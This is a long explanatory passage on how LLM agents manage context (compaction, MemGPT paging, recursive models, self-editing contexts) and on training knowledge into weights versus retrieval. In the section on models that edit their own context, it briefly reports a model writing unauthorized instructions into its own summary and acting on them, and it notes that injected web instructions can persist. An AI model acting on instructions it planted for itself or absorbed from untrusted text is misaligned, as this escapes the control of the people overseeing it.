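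Other work supports this. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested data-analysis agents that rewrote their memory at every step. Their prompts stayed at about three times the size of the first prompt instead of growing to fourteen times, but output grew 2.3 to 3.5 times and total cost rose 1.2 to 1.8 times. Some agents also began to check results repeatedly. With one of the systems, 42% of GPT-5.5's runs reached 100 or more calls, while none of its runs without compaction did.

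Compaction also loses part of the saving from prompt caching, because the new summary no longer matches the stored text. The loss is small when compaction is rare. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) estimates that 96% of the prompt tokens in its compacted sessions could have come from a cache, against 98% without compaction. The compacted sessions used as many tokens overall but cost 13% less per solved task, because the agents finished more tasks. At list prices, compaction is more useful for letting an agent work past the end of its window than for lowering the bill.

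### Paging notes in and out

A summary is less risky if the original text survives somewhere. Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, borrowed a solution from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine contains. Their system works like this:

1. The program adds each new message to a queue in the input and also saves it in a searchable log outside the model.
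2. When the input fills about 70% of the window, the program inserts a warning. The model can then call functions to save important facts, either in a block of notes that stays in the input or in an outside archive.
3. When the window is full, the program removes messages from the queue, for example half a window's worth, and generates a new running summary from the old summary and the removed messages.
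4. If the model later needs something that is no longer in the input, it calls a search function, and the program adds the results to the end of the queue.

The notes and the queue are context memory, and the log and the archive are an external store. The model decides what to move between the two.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT on questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly from a summary of the sessions and 92.5% with MemGPT, which could search the full log. The newer GPT-4 Turbo scored 35.3% and 93.4%. These results are weak evidence about long contexts, because the full log would have fitted into either model's window. Five sessions of about a dozen messages each come to roughly 3,000 tokens, at the 50 tokens per message that Packer and colleagues assume elsewhere.

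### Leaving the text in a file

A long document doesn't have to enter the context in full. Belcak and colleagues stored long inputs as files and gave the model ordinary search commands such as grep, plus a command that reads at most 8,000 characters at a time. For a translation question that came with a grammar book of about a million characters, the model searched for a word from the sentence and then read the 36 lines around a match.

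On seven benchmarks with long inputs, this method did at least as well as pasting in the full text in nearly every case. On LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% with the method and 68.0% with the full text. On a smaller set of questions about several reports at once, it scored 84% with the method and 65% with the full text. On LOONG, which has 1,600 questions about financial, legal and academic documents, both models scored higher with the method, and the cost at list prices fell by at least 60%.

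The largest gains are less convincing. On RULER, Opus 4.5 found 95.7% of the required items by searching, against 62.5% from the pasted text, but the inputs were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long and the model's window holds only 200,000. GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of about a million tokens and still got only 65.5% from the pasted text. Yen and colleagues found that the same model scored close to the maximum on parts of RULER at 512,000 tokens, so the baseline looks too weak. The searching model could also take many steps, while the model given the pasted text had to answer at once. The results support a narrower claim, that a model with a search tool rarely needs the whole text in its context. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out tasks for which a long context helps.

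### Recursive language models

Keyword search works when the answer is in a few places. The earlier question of how many policies mention a 30-day limit requires reading every document, whatever words it uses. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a model write programs that do such reading in bulk:

1. The program stores the whole text as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model only the text's length, its opening words and how to access the rest.
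2. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it up, or sends pieces of it to other model calls with a question about each piece.
3. The program runs the code and shows the model only a short extract of anything it prints. Full results stay in variables.
4. The model and the program repeat steps 2 and 3 until the code stores a final answer.

For the firm, the code could loop over the 5,000 documents, ask a small model whether each one sets a limit of 30 days or a month, and count the yeses. The calls would cover all 5 million tokens, five times what the window holds, but each call would include only one document. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest model in that family, so the input would cost about 50 cents, compared with $50 for Astra.

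Zhang, Kraska and Khattab ran GPT-5 in this way, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering the calls about pieces. They compared it with GPT-5 reading the text directly, with compaction, and with OpenCode, a coding agent that had the text in a file. The scores are out of 100:

| Task | Input tokens | Pasted text | Compaction | Coding agent with a file | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 91.3 |
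| Questions about program code | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
| Counting over nearly every line | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Comparing nearly every pair of lines | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 58.0 |

The zero in the first row means only that the text didn't fit. On the first two tasks the coding agent did slightly better than the recursive model, so searching a file was enough. The recursive method was far ahead only in the last row, where the input was shortest. That task was hard because it required many comparisons, and a program can loop over pairs of lines without skipping any. Compaction is a poor fit here because it has to discard lines that the answer depends on. It was also at a disadvantage because GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, wrote its summaries. The recursive runs cost about as much as the alternatives on average, though costs varied widely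 between questions.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a later attempt to reproduce the method with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports that models can overthink and make redundant calls, which causes long delays, badly formatted answers and very high token use. A program that controls its own loops therefore needs a limit on how many calls and tokens it can use.

### Models that edit their own context

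With compaction, the surrounding program decides when to shorten the context and how. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Context Language Models*, leave both decisions to the model. An ordinary model can only add to its context. If c is the context at step t and ⊕ means "followed by", then

c(t+1) = c(t) ⊕ model(c(t))

A context language model produces the next context itself:

c(t+1) = model(c(t))

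The program copies the context into a file, tells the model where it is, and lets the model edit it with ordinary commands. The edited file becomes the input for the next step. If the model doesn't edit the file, the program adds the model's output to the end of the context as usual. One model wrote a loop that replaced old search results with a line saying what it had searched for. Another kept a scoreboard of its helper agents and updated it 163 times, which held its context at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens.

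Shao and colleagues built four simple tests to show why a summary isn't always enough. In one, a user sends moves for a Sudoku board, and the model must keep the board up to date. An agent that summarizes has to write out the board again and can lose or invent entries, while an agent that edits its context changes one cell. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.4% when it edited its own context and about 53% when it used summaries. Editing also used 21.5% less computation.

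Developers can also train for this skill. Shao and colleagues trained the small Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and giving correct runs an extra reward for using less computation than other correct runs. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 28.8% to 42.5%. The same model trained to work with summaries reached about the same accuracy, rising from 34.7% to 42.1%, but the editing model used 39% less computation. *Editing as Language* (2026) describes a more restricted version, in which a model learns to drop, rewrite or add numbered blocks of its context.

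When a system edits the middle of a context, the provider can't use the prompt cache for anything after the change and has to recompute it. To avoid this, Shao and colleagues keep the old keys and values for the remaining text, even though the model computed them when the deleted text was still there. This cut computation by a further 35% on BrowseComp-Plus without hurting accuracy. Editing also creates a security risk, because a malicious instruction from a web page could get into the edited context and stay there. Shao and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of a model that wrote unauthorized instructions into its own summary and later acted on them.

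### Seven methods compared

Xia and colleagues, whose search agents often gave up long before their windows were full, also tested seven remedies. These are the average percentages of correct answers over three sets of search questions:

| What happens to the history | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps everything | 54.4 | 51.8 |
| Summary when the context reaches a set length | 59.3 | 60.4 |
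| Summary every 10 turns | 60.7 | 58.2 |
| Summary when recent steps show little progress | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| At a set length, delete all tool results except the last | 60.3 | 59.5 |
| Delete tool results older than three turns | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| Delete tool results older than three turns, and summarize at a set length | 62.9 | 60.2 |
| Hand subtasks to helper agents that report back briefly | 64.9 | 57.5 |

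Every method of shortening the context beat keeping all of it. The best method depended on the model, with helper agents ranking first for Qwen3.5 and last for GLM-4.7. Deleting old search results did about as well as summarizing them, perhaps because an agent can repeat a search.

Shorter contexts helped mainly by keeping the agents searching. On BrowseComp, summarizing at a set length raised GLM-4.7's tool calls per question from 28 to 63 and its accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%. Only 1.4% of runs still ended with the agent giving up or giving a wrong answer it was unsure of, but 41.6% now used all 100 turns without answering. Since extra searching explains much of the gain, Xia and colleagues also tried running the plain agent several times and discarding the runs that had given up or expressed doubt. On the benchmarks where agents gave up less often, this approach matched or beat the seven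 methods with the same number of tool calls.

### Deciding what to drop before the question comes

Suppose a customer mentions early in a long chat that a coat was bought in the sale, which means a return period of 14 days instead of 45. The remark doesn't matter yet, so the summary of the chat leaves it out. When the customer asks for the return deadline an hour later, the summary lacks the detail needed to answer correctly.

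All these ways of shortening a history share this weakness, because the system has to choose what stays in the context before the next question arrives. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) calls a summary a prediction about the session's future needs, and *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) names the problem "write-before-query". *KVMem* (2026) gives a short proof that no summarizer can avoid it. A summary is shorter than the history, so some different histories must produce the same summary. If two chats differ only in the remark about the sale and end up with the same summary, the model gets the same input for both, which doesn't show whether the deadline is 14 days or 45.

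Belcak and colleagues give a purer example, an agent that records coin tosses. No toss is more important than another, and a fixed-length summary must eventually lose some of them, so the agent may not have the result of a particular toss when someone asks for it.

Losses add up over repeated summaries. If, for illustration, each summary keeps a given fact with probability 0.95, the fact survives ten summaries with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, and twenty with probability 0.36. Real losses can be far less gradual. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) followed ten facts through 246 summaries and found that every summary contained either all ten or none. When the facts got back into the context by accident, they lasted about one more summary, so the true rate in that test was much lower than 0.95.

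In *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), an agent read a long document in pieces and had to remember twelve facts. With repeated summaries it recalled 33% to 56% of them, doing worst when it summarized most often. When it could retrieve what it had dropped, it recalled about 95% however often it summarized. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) compressed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length and then asked Claude about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% correctly and reported the other 60% as missing. Reporting a fact as missing is better than giving a wrong answer, but 20 questions are too few to rely on.

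A system that keeps the original text can recover the lost information. *Mnemon* (2026) keeps dated raw records and waits until a question arrives to select the relevant ones. It was 7.3 points more accurate than a system that used the same model to organize memories in advance. However, recovering information takes extra searching. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), agents that had lost information through compression made three times as many retrievals to get it back, and they still completed fewer tasks.

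A log also helps only if the model searches it. The summary of the chat about the coat doesn't show that anything is missing, so the chatbot has no particular reason to search.

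## Why some designers want knowledge in the weights, and what they give up

Some designers want to avoid this searching by training the knowledge into the weights. Engram, a startup that launched in 2026, gives each team its own model and trains it on the team's documents and conversations. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, and its researcher Jack Morris have a commercial interest in this approach, but they don't propose to abandon retrieval. Morris expects a typical system to train perhaps once a day and still search on every request.

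They and others who favor weights mainly claim that models get less accurate as the context fills, that text costs money every time a model reads it, that a search returns only what someone asks for, and that reading leaves the model no more skilled than before.

### Accuracy in a full context

In the conference talk *Stuffing Context is not Memory, Updating Weights is*, Morris (2025) pointed out that a model can accept a long input and still use it badly. He cited Chroma's tests, which he read as showing severe performance losses starting at about 10,000 tokens in one setting.

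Newer models have removed much of this loss for plainly stated facts, but not for long series of changes. Training is a poor remedy for those, because the material goes out of date while the model is learning it. The accuracy argument for putting knowledge in the weights is also much weaker against a chatbot that reads ten retrieved chunks than against one that reads the whole handbook. It is strongest when a task needs a large, stable body of knowledge all at once.

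### Paying to read the same text again

Knowledge in the weights adds no input tokens. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, a 2026 podcast interview, Biderman said that a trained model can answer a question in 100 tokens when a leading model would need 100,000 tokens of searching and reading. Lin asked why a company should pay for its agents to read the same files repeatedly, often to answer the same question from different people.

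Dwarkesh Patel calculated in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that Llama 3 70B's weights come to 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training text, about 35 million times less than its cache needs for each token of context. This ratio overstates the advantage of weights, because a model can quote its context word for word but can't recite most of its training text. The ratio would also fall to about 95,000 with DeepSeek's newest cache, which uses 890 bytes per token.

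Caches have become smaller and reusable, but when the interviewer asked Lin whether caching solved the cost problem, she answered "to some extent". *MemOnce* (2026) goes further, describing a model that stores compressed memories of what it has read and loads the relevant ones on demand, so its active memory stays the same size however long the history gets.

Whether training is cheaper depends mostly on how often people use the knowledge before it changes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives the average cost of a query over N uses as

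average cost = (cost of building + cost of upkeep) / N + cost of answering one query

Suppose it costs the firm $500 to train the handbook into a model (an invented figure), and input costs $10 per million tokens. The number of questions needed to recover the $500 depends on what the training replaces:

| What the model would otherwise read | Cost per question | Questions to recover $500 |
|---|---|---|
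| 100,000 tokens, no caching | $1.00 | 500 |
| 100,000 tokens, from a cache at $0.25 per million | $0.025 | 20,000 |
| 5,000 retrieved tokens, no caching | $0.05 | 10,000 |

If the handbook changes every week and the firm retrains each time, it needs that many questions every week. Biderman's hundredfold saving applies to an agent that would otherwise do long research for each answer, but a simple refund question doesn't need that. Morris conceded that training costs more than current systems overall.

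### What nobody thought to search for

Lin mainly objects that retrieval can't make a connection nobody asked for. An employee who notices that a colleague is researching a topic may recall related work elsewhere in the company and mention it. Lin argues that such associations "can only happen in weights". In the refund example, someone might ask the chatbot to polish an advertisement that promises "30 days to change your mind". The system may never search the refund policy, because the request isn't a question about refunds, but a model that had learned the handbook could point out the mistake.

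Morris described a related problem with a collection made up half of Visa documents and half of Mastercard documents. A general embedding model places the two brands close together because they are nearly the same compared with all other possible subjects, so a question about one returns passages about the other. Taking neighboring documents into account when embedding each one separates the brands, so better retrieval can fix this failure. Morris thinks it can't fix failures where the answer depends on the collection as a whole and no way of chunking it puts everything the model needs into the input.

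Agents that search repeatedly weaken this claim considerably. When an audience member raised them, Morris accepted that an agent could in principle read a whole collection and reason about it, and objected only to the expense. For questions that someone actually asks, his argument therefore depends on cost, and a program that sends the documents to a cheap model one at a time can already do this reading for about 50 cents. He also acknowledged that it is hard to build a convincing test that ordinary retrieval can't pass. The claim still holds for Lin's unprompted connection, because an agent can make it only if it has some reason to look.

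Training doesn't guarantee such connections either. Morris's team trained a model on a financial report from the company 3M until it predicted the text almost perfectly. Asked for a poem about 3M in fiscal year 2025, the model wrote "The passage of a passage is a poem" and stopped. It had memorized the report but couldn't use it. Training on varied questions and restatements made from the documents works better, but Morris (2026), in *Scaling Compute on Context*, reported that Engram's early experiments reached a plateau where more generated data or longer training no longer helped.

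### Does experience build into skill?

An agent that keeps notes may have thousands of them after a year, but its weights are the same as on its first day. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) call this the "frozen novice" problem. They compare such an agent to physics students, who sort problems by surface features such as an inclined plane, while experts sort them by principles such as the conservation of energy. In their view, experts have reorganized what they know, which collecting more examples would not have done.

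Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that storing examples is an inefficient way to learn. Suppose the firm has k rules and every hard question combines two of them, such as the rule for sale items and the rule for faulty goods. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the store holds worked answers for n of them. The system gets those right. For the other pairs the frozen model has to reason from similar examples, and it succeeds at most a fraction a of the time. Its accuracy over all pairs is then at most

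n/N + (1 − n/N) × a

To reach a target accuracy T, the store therefore needs

n ≥ N × (T − a) / (1 − a)

With 100 rules there are 4,950 pairs. If *a* is 60% and the target is 90%, the store needs at least 3,713 worked answers. With 200 rules it needs at least 14,925. If a suitable learner stores the method of combining rules in its weights, the number of examples it needs depends on how complicated the method is, not on the number of pairs.

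The result depends mainly on a, the rate at which the frozen model combines unfamiliar rules correctly after reading a few examples. If a is already 90%, the required number falls to zero, as Xu and colleagues say. Better models and longer contexts both raise a. The proof compares the frozen model with an idealized learner, and it doesn't show that fine-tuning a large language model comes close to that learner. Xu and colleagues report no experiment on a leading model with matched computing budgets. They say their claim would be refuted in a given field if a frozen system with notes consistently matched an updated one on new combinations, given the same experience and resources.

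The rest of the "frozen novice" claim is true by definition, but it matters less than it sounds. The chatbot could not state the refund rule without the handbook, and the firm has no plans to remove the handbook.

Patel illustrates the point about skill with a student who tries the saxophone once, writes down what went wrong, and hands the notes to another student who has never played. He argues that no amount of notes would make the second student a saxophonist. In *Why We Need Continual Learning*, an essay from the investment firm a16z, Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026) add that some knowledge can't be put into words, such as the visual texture that distinguishes a tumor from a harmless artifact in a scan.

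As Patel points out, a model needs far more examples to learn something through training than by reading it. The coding tool Cursor keeps updating the model that suggests edits, but that model learns only which suggestions programmers accept, and it does so from more than 400 million requests a day. A single firm's refund questions are far too few for that kind of training, while a model can pick up a rule from one sentence in its context.

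An agent can also build up something like skill through written notes. Voyager, which plays Minecraft, writes a short program for each task it masters and saves the program for reuse. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, Voyager found 3.3 times as many items as the systems it was compared with, without any change to its weights. Nathan Lambert, replying to Patel in the newsletter Interconnects, called continual learning (gaining knowledge and skill over time without losing the old) "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and written memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

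But notes don't improve a model reliably. In an experiment in *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a 30-billion-parameter model answered the same 50 questions with and without notes from earlier conversations. The notes raised its score by 7.1 points after 64 conversations, but lowered it by 10.4 after 128 and by 13.9 after 256. Even when the notes were pruned regularly, the model did worse with them than without them. The experiment covered only one model and one memory system.

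*Prosaic Continual Learning*, another version of the *When Memories Get Good* essay, accepts that a system relying on notes alone becomes more intelligent only when the next model comes out. But a firm can give the same notes to the new model on the day of release. A firm that had trained its knowledge into the old model's weights would have to train it into the new one again, if it could. Biderman said that Engram needs access to a model's weights, so it works most easily with open models, and the strongest models are closed.

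### Could a long enough context do the same job?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argued around the time of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that a very long context could serve as continual learning. A model that can see all its past work can learn from its mistakes, as it learns from examples in a prompt. But the context has to be long enough to hold that work. An agent that watches a computer screen at two frames a second, with 250 tokens per frame, uses up a million tokens in about half an hour. Ten million tokens would last about six hours, and 10 billion about eight months.

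Text is far more compact. Epoch AI estimated that someone who reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks at speaking speed for six hours goes through roughly 100,000 tokens a day, or about 35 million a year.

Critics of the idea reply that much of what people learn at work is tacit, and a written record loses it. Epoch AI accepted that this is partly true, but answered that a model with a vast window could spend idle time reorganizing its record and drawing connections, or could keep the knowledge in a trained KV cache, which holds more detail than a summary. The second proposal is close to what the advocates of weights want, since training would produce the numbers in the cache. Epoch AI also warned that models can lose track of what they are doing long before the window is full, as some did when they ran a simulated vending-machine business and lost large sums.

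The window has hardly grown since. Epoch AI noted that context lengths had been growing thirtyfold a year, but Gemini 2.5 Pro already had a million-token window, and the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 have about the same. Memory is no longer the obvious obstacle. A year of text, 35 million tokens, would take 11.5 TB in Llama 3 70B's cache but only 31 GB in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, which fits on a single H100. Price is still a problem. At Claude Fable 5.1's rate for cached tokens, reading the year once would cost $8.75, so a task in which an agent reread it at each of 100 steps would cost $875. Google decided not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because of its cost.

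Patel takes the proposal seriously, since people often say that new employees take six months to become useful, and six months of work might one day fit in a context window. He rejects it because everything the model learned would stay in one session. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) says that reasoning over a temporary context doesn't count as continual learning. This is partly a dispute over definitions, because Epoch AI's requires only that a model keep acting on new information.

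### The refund rule as text and as weights

Over years of running the chatbot, the firm may change its refund period from 30 days to 45. With retrieval, someone edits one page, and the next search can return the new rule. At Morris's 2025 talk, a listener asked how a company with its knowledge in the weights should handle almost the same case, the reversal of a one-line policy. The listener wanted to know whether to train again from the original model or update the already trained one, and how to stop the old policy from coming back. Morris suggested removing obsolete documents from the training data, but he had no established method. Biderman also called it a challenge to imprint facts that keep changing.

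Aubakirova and Bornstein point out that lasting rules and temporary facts end up in the same weights, so updating one can damage the other. An update may also fail to change answers that depend on the new fact. For example, a model that has learned to output "45 days" for the return period might still generate a reply telling a customer on day 40 that it is too late to return a coat.

Keeping knowledge as text doesn't settle every conflict, though. If a dozen other pages still mention 30 days, a simple search will keep returning them, and simple training on those pages would keep reinforcing the old rule. With either method, someone has to decide which document is in force.

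If an employee doubts an answer, a RAG system can show the page it used, which a model answering from its weights can't do. That model can still write "see section 4 of the returns policy", but the employee needs a copy of the policy to check the reference, so the firm has to keep the external store anyway.

Deleting data is harder. If a customer asks the firm to erase her records, it has to delete the files and also find every summary and index built from them. The index matters because its embeddings can reveal the original text, even though they look like meaningless lists of numbers. Morris and his collaborators recovered 92% of 32-token texts word for word from their embeddings alone.

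If the firm has also trained a model on her records, deleting the files doesn't change the weights. Machine unlearning tries to remove information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, typically by adjusting the weights until the model stops producing that information. But a model that no longer gives the customer's address when asked directly may still reveal it in answer to a different question, so the change in behavior doesn't prove that the data is gone. Aubakirova and Bornstein call unlearning impossible at present because training has no operation for subtraction. That is too strong if the firm only wants the chatbot to stop mentioning her, but about right if it has to guarantee erasure. The firm can be certain her data is gone if it retrains the model from scratch without her records.

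Retraining is much cheaper if the firm has put its own data into a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay frozen. The firm can discard the adapter and train a new one on the remaining documents. Xu and colleagues recommend such adapters for lasting knowledge, along with saved versions and a record of where each training example came from. They would keep personal, temporary and fast-changing information as text. Morris suggested giving each user an adapter of a few megabytes, which would make it possible to erase a person's data by deleting one file. At 5 MB each, adapters for 100 million users would take up 500 TB.

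Restricting who can see a document follows a similar pattern. If only managers may read the salary policy, the search can check who is asking and leave that page out, and the model can't repeat a page it never received. A model trained on the salary policy can draw on it in every conversation. The firm can train it to refuse such questions, but clever wording may get around the refusal. Engram addresses this with a separate model for each team, which works when permissions follow team boundaries. If a firm has ten groups of documents and employees may have access to any mixture of them, there are 1,024 combinations, too many to train an adapter for each. A column in Communications of the ACM raises the related question of how a model whose weights change in use can stay coherent when many parties use it at the same time.

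An administrator can read memory stored in files to see what the system remembers about a customer. With weights, the administrator can only ask the model questions, and a blank answer may mean that the model knows nothing about the customer or that the question was badly phrased.

### Weights that change after testing

Developers test a model's safety before releasing it, but the results apply to the weights they tested, and further training changes those weights. According to Aubakirova and Bornstein, even narrow fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways, and nobody can permanently certify a model that keeps changing. Hou and colleagues cite evidence that training on one new task after another erodes a model's general ability, its ability to follow instructions, and its safety training.

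Giving each team its own model multiplies the work. A provider that updated models for 1,000 teams daily would create 365,000 versions a year, and each would need at least an automatic check. Xu and colleagues propose such checks, with a return to the previous version whenever an update makes the model worse, but they describe making them reliable at scale as an open problem. Editing the handbook also changes what the chatbot says, but it leaves the tested weights unchanged, and the firm can restore the old page in a minute.

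Planted documents can still mislead a model that relies on text in its context, and an agent that saves notes may carry the false text into later sessions. The firm can find and delete a planted document, but if it has already trained a model on it, the damage is harder to locate and undo.

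## How facts get into weights, and how many fit

To put its handbook into a model's weights, the firm would continue the model's original training on the handbook's 5 million tokens. The model soon learns to predict that text very well, but it may still fail to tell an employee how long customers have to return an item, because predicting a page and answering questions about it are different skills.

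### What a training step changes

At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the average, over the whole text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −(1/n) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2) + … + ln p(token n)]

The training program then works out the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

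new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose the model has read "Customers may return an item within" and gives "30" a probability of 60% and "45" a probability of 2%. The page continues with "45", so the loss at this token is −ln 0.02, or 3.9. The gradient of the loss with respect to each token's score is that token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct. Training therefore raises the score of "45" in proportion to 0.98 and lowers the score of "30" in proportion to 0.60. If one step moved the scores by twice those amounts, "45" would rise to about 20% and the loss would fall to 1.6. A second step, computed the same way from the new probabilities, would raise "45" to 59%.

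Training changes the scores only indirectly, by adjusting the weights that produced them from the model's internal vector for "Customers may return an item within". An employee's question, "Can I send back a coat after five weeks?", produces a different vector, so the update carries over only to the extent that the weights treat the two vectors alike. The loss also measures only how well the model predicts the page. Once the model can recite the page, the gradient is close to zero, even if the model can't answer a question about it.

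In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) describe an extreme case from their earlier experiments. When each invented person had just one biography with fixed wording, a model could memorize the text word for word but use almost none of the facts to answer questions. Morris's model trained on the 3M report seems to have failed in the same way.

A model with a low average loss can still fail to recite a text exactly. A model that always writes its most probable token is certain to write the correct one if that token has a probability above 0.5, since no other token can be more probable. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, point out that an average over many tokens hides those below 0.5. If a page has 100 tokens, 99 of them at a probability of 0.99 and the "45" at 0.10, the average loss is only 0.03, yet the model may well write "30". In their tests of exact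 recall, the first error usually came at or near one of a few hard-to-learn tokens, and everything after it tended to go wrong because the model was continuing from incorrect text. Ordinary training keeps spending effort on tokens that are already above 0.5. When they shifted that effort to the tokens still below it, one adapter on Qwen3-8B went from reproducing 40% of the tokens in a long text to 91%. The gains on Llama 3.1 8B were smaller, and one version of the method did worse there than ordinary training once the adapter was large enough.

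### Trained on "A is B", asked for A

If the handbook contains the sentence "The manager of the Leeds warehouse is Maria Ortiz", a model trained on it may be able to name the manager of the Leeds warehouse but not say what job Maria Ortiz has. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*.

*The Reversal Curse* describes fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. There were 30 facts of this type, each in 30 wordings that kept the description before the name. The model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, the model, given the description, assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Bigger models, more data and extra facts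 stated in both directions made no difference.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with facts from its ordinary training. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what the training text contained, and GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private people.

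If the sentence is in the context instead, models reverse it easily. Attention can match the question's "Maria Ortiz" to the same words in the input and read the words next to them. A RAG chatbot that retrieves the right page can therefore answer both questions.

The reversal curse comes from the training loss. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, a model that reads from left to right and trains on "A is B" learns to predict B from A, but nothing in the sentence trains it to predict A from B. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked out the effect on the weights of a one-layer transformer. One set of weights maps the As to the Bs, and a separate set maps the Bs back to the As. Training on the forward sentences fills in the first set but leaves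 the second with the same score for every possible A, so the model can only guess.

Several remedies have appeared since 2023:

- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, forwards and with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This doubles the training text. With the same total computation as ordinary training, the resulting models did far better on reversed questions.
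- Ma and colleagues added sentences that state no new fact, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that fit all the sentences, and in the one-layer model those weights also contain the link back. On 100 invented couples, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model went from almost 0% to about 50% on reversed questions. It did best when the names were single-token numbers (nearly 100%) and worst when names were three tokens long (10%), which is bad news for Maria Ortiz.
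- Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested a method that shows the model a sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the full sentence. Ordinary training of a 4-billion-parameter model still scored close to zero on reversals. With the blanks it scored 45% on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities and 17% on nonsense words.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the gain vanished if training never blanked out the A, so training has to include predicting A from B at some point. When the model succeeded, its internal vectors for a fact and for the reverse of that fact were about as far apart as those of unrelated facts. The simplest reading is that it had stored a separate entry for each direction instead of one fact it could use either way. These were small models, so the results don't show how badly the largest models of late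 2026 are affected, but they do show that the basic problem remains and that a firm training a model on its handbook should state each important fact in both directions.

### Rewriting the handbook before training on it

Facts widely covered on the web appear in a model's training data in thousands of forms, including encyclopedia entries, forum arguments, quiz questions and passing remarks. A firm's refund rule may appear on only one page. The standard remedy is to have a language model restate the rule in many different ways and train on the results.

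Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried this on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Their program prompts GPT-4 Turbo to list the people, places and concepts in a document, then to write texts about how pairs and triples from that list relate to each other in the document. For the handbook, one text might cover the refund period and sale items, and another the refund period and the warehouse in Leeds. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the original.

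After training on this text, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, without access to the documents. GPT-4 scored 86.1% when given the right document, and Llama without the extra training scored 60.4% when it could search the documents. Training Llama on only the original 1.3 million tokens lowered its accuracy. Training on simple rephrasings helped only a little, and by 38 million tokens it was clearly falling behind training on this text.

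If one page links A to B and another links B to C, a model trained on both pages tends to learn those two links but not the one from A to C. Rephrasing either page never produces that link, but a text relating A to C does. Yang and colleagues built a mathematical model of the process on this idea, and it fits their measured accuracy well. It implies a ceiling, because generated text can spell out only what follows from the documents. Below that ceiling, accuracy grew with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each equal gain needed several times as much text as the one before.

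At the same ratio, the 5-million-token handbook would need 1.75 billion tokens of generated text, which would cost $87,500 at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens. A small model could write it for a tiny fraction of that, but the results depend on how good the writing model is. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee et al., 2026) found that training on questions written by GPT-4.1 gave consistently better results than training on questions written by Llama 3.1 8B.

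Their study suggests that far less text can be enough if it takes the right form. They trained adapters on 15 recent machine-learning papers and had a language model grade the answers to 450 questions about them. The average grades were:

| Training text | Average tokens | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 947 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 1,401 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
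| Summaries, questions and answers | 2,995 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Original, summaries, rewrites, questions and answers | 4,088 | 6.8 | 5.6 |

Training on questions and answers gave the largest gain per token, partly because the test also consisted of questions, so the model practiced what the test measured. This is not a serious problem for the firm, because a refund chatbot also answers questions. It would matter more if the firm wanted the model to notice the rule while editing an advertisement.

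### LoRA adapters

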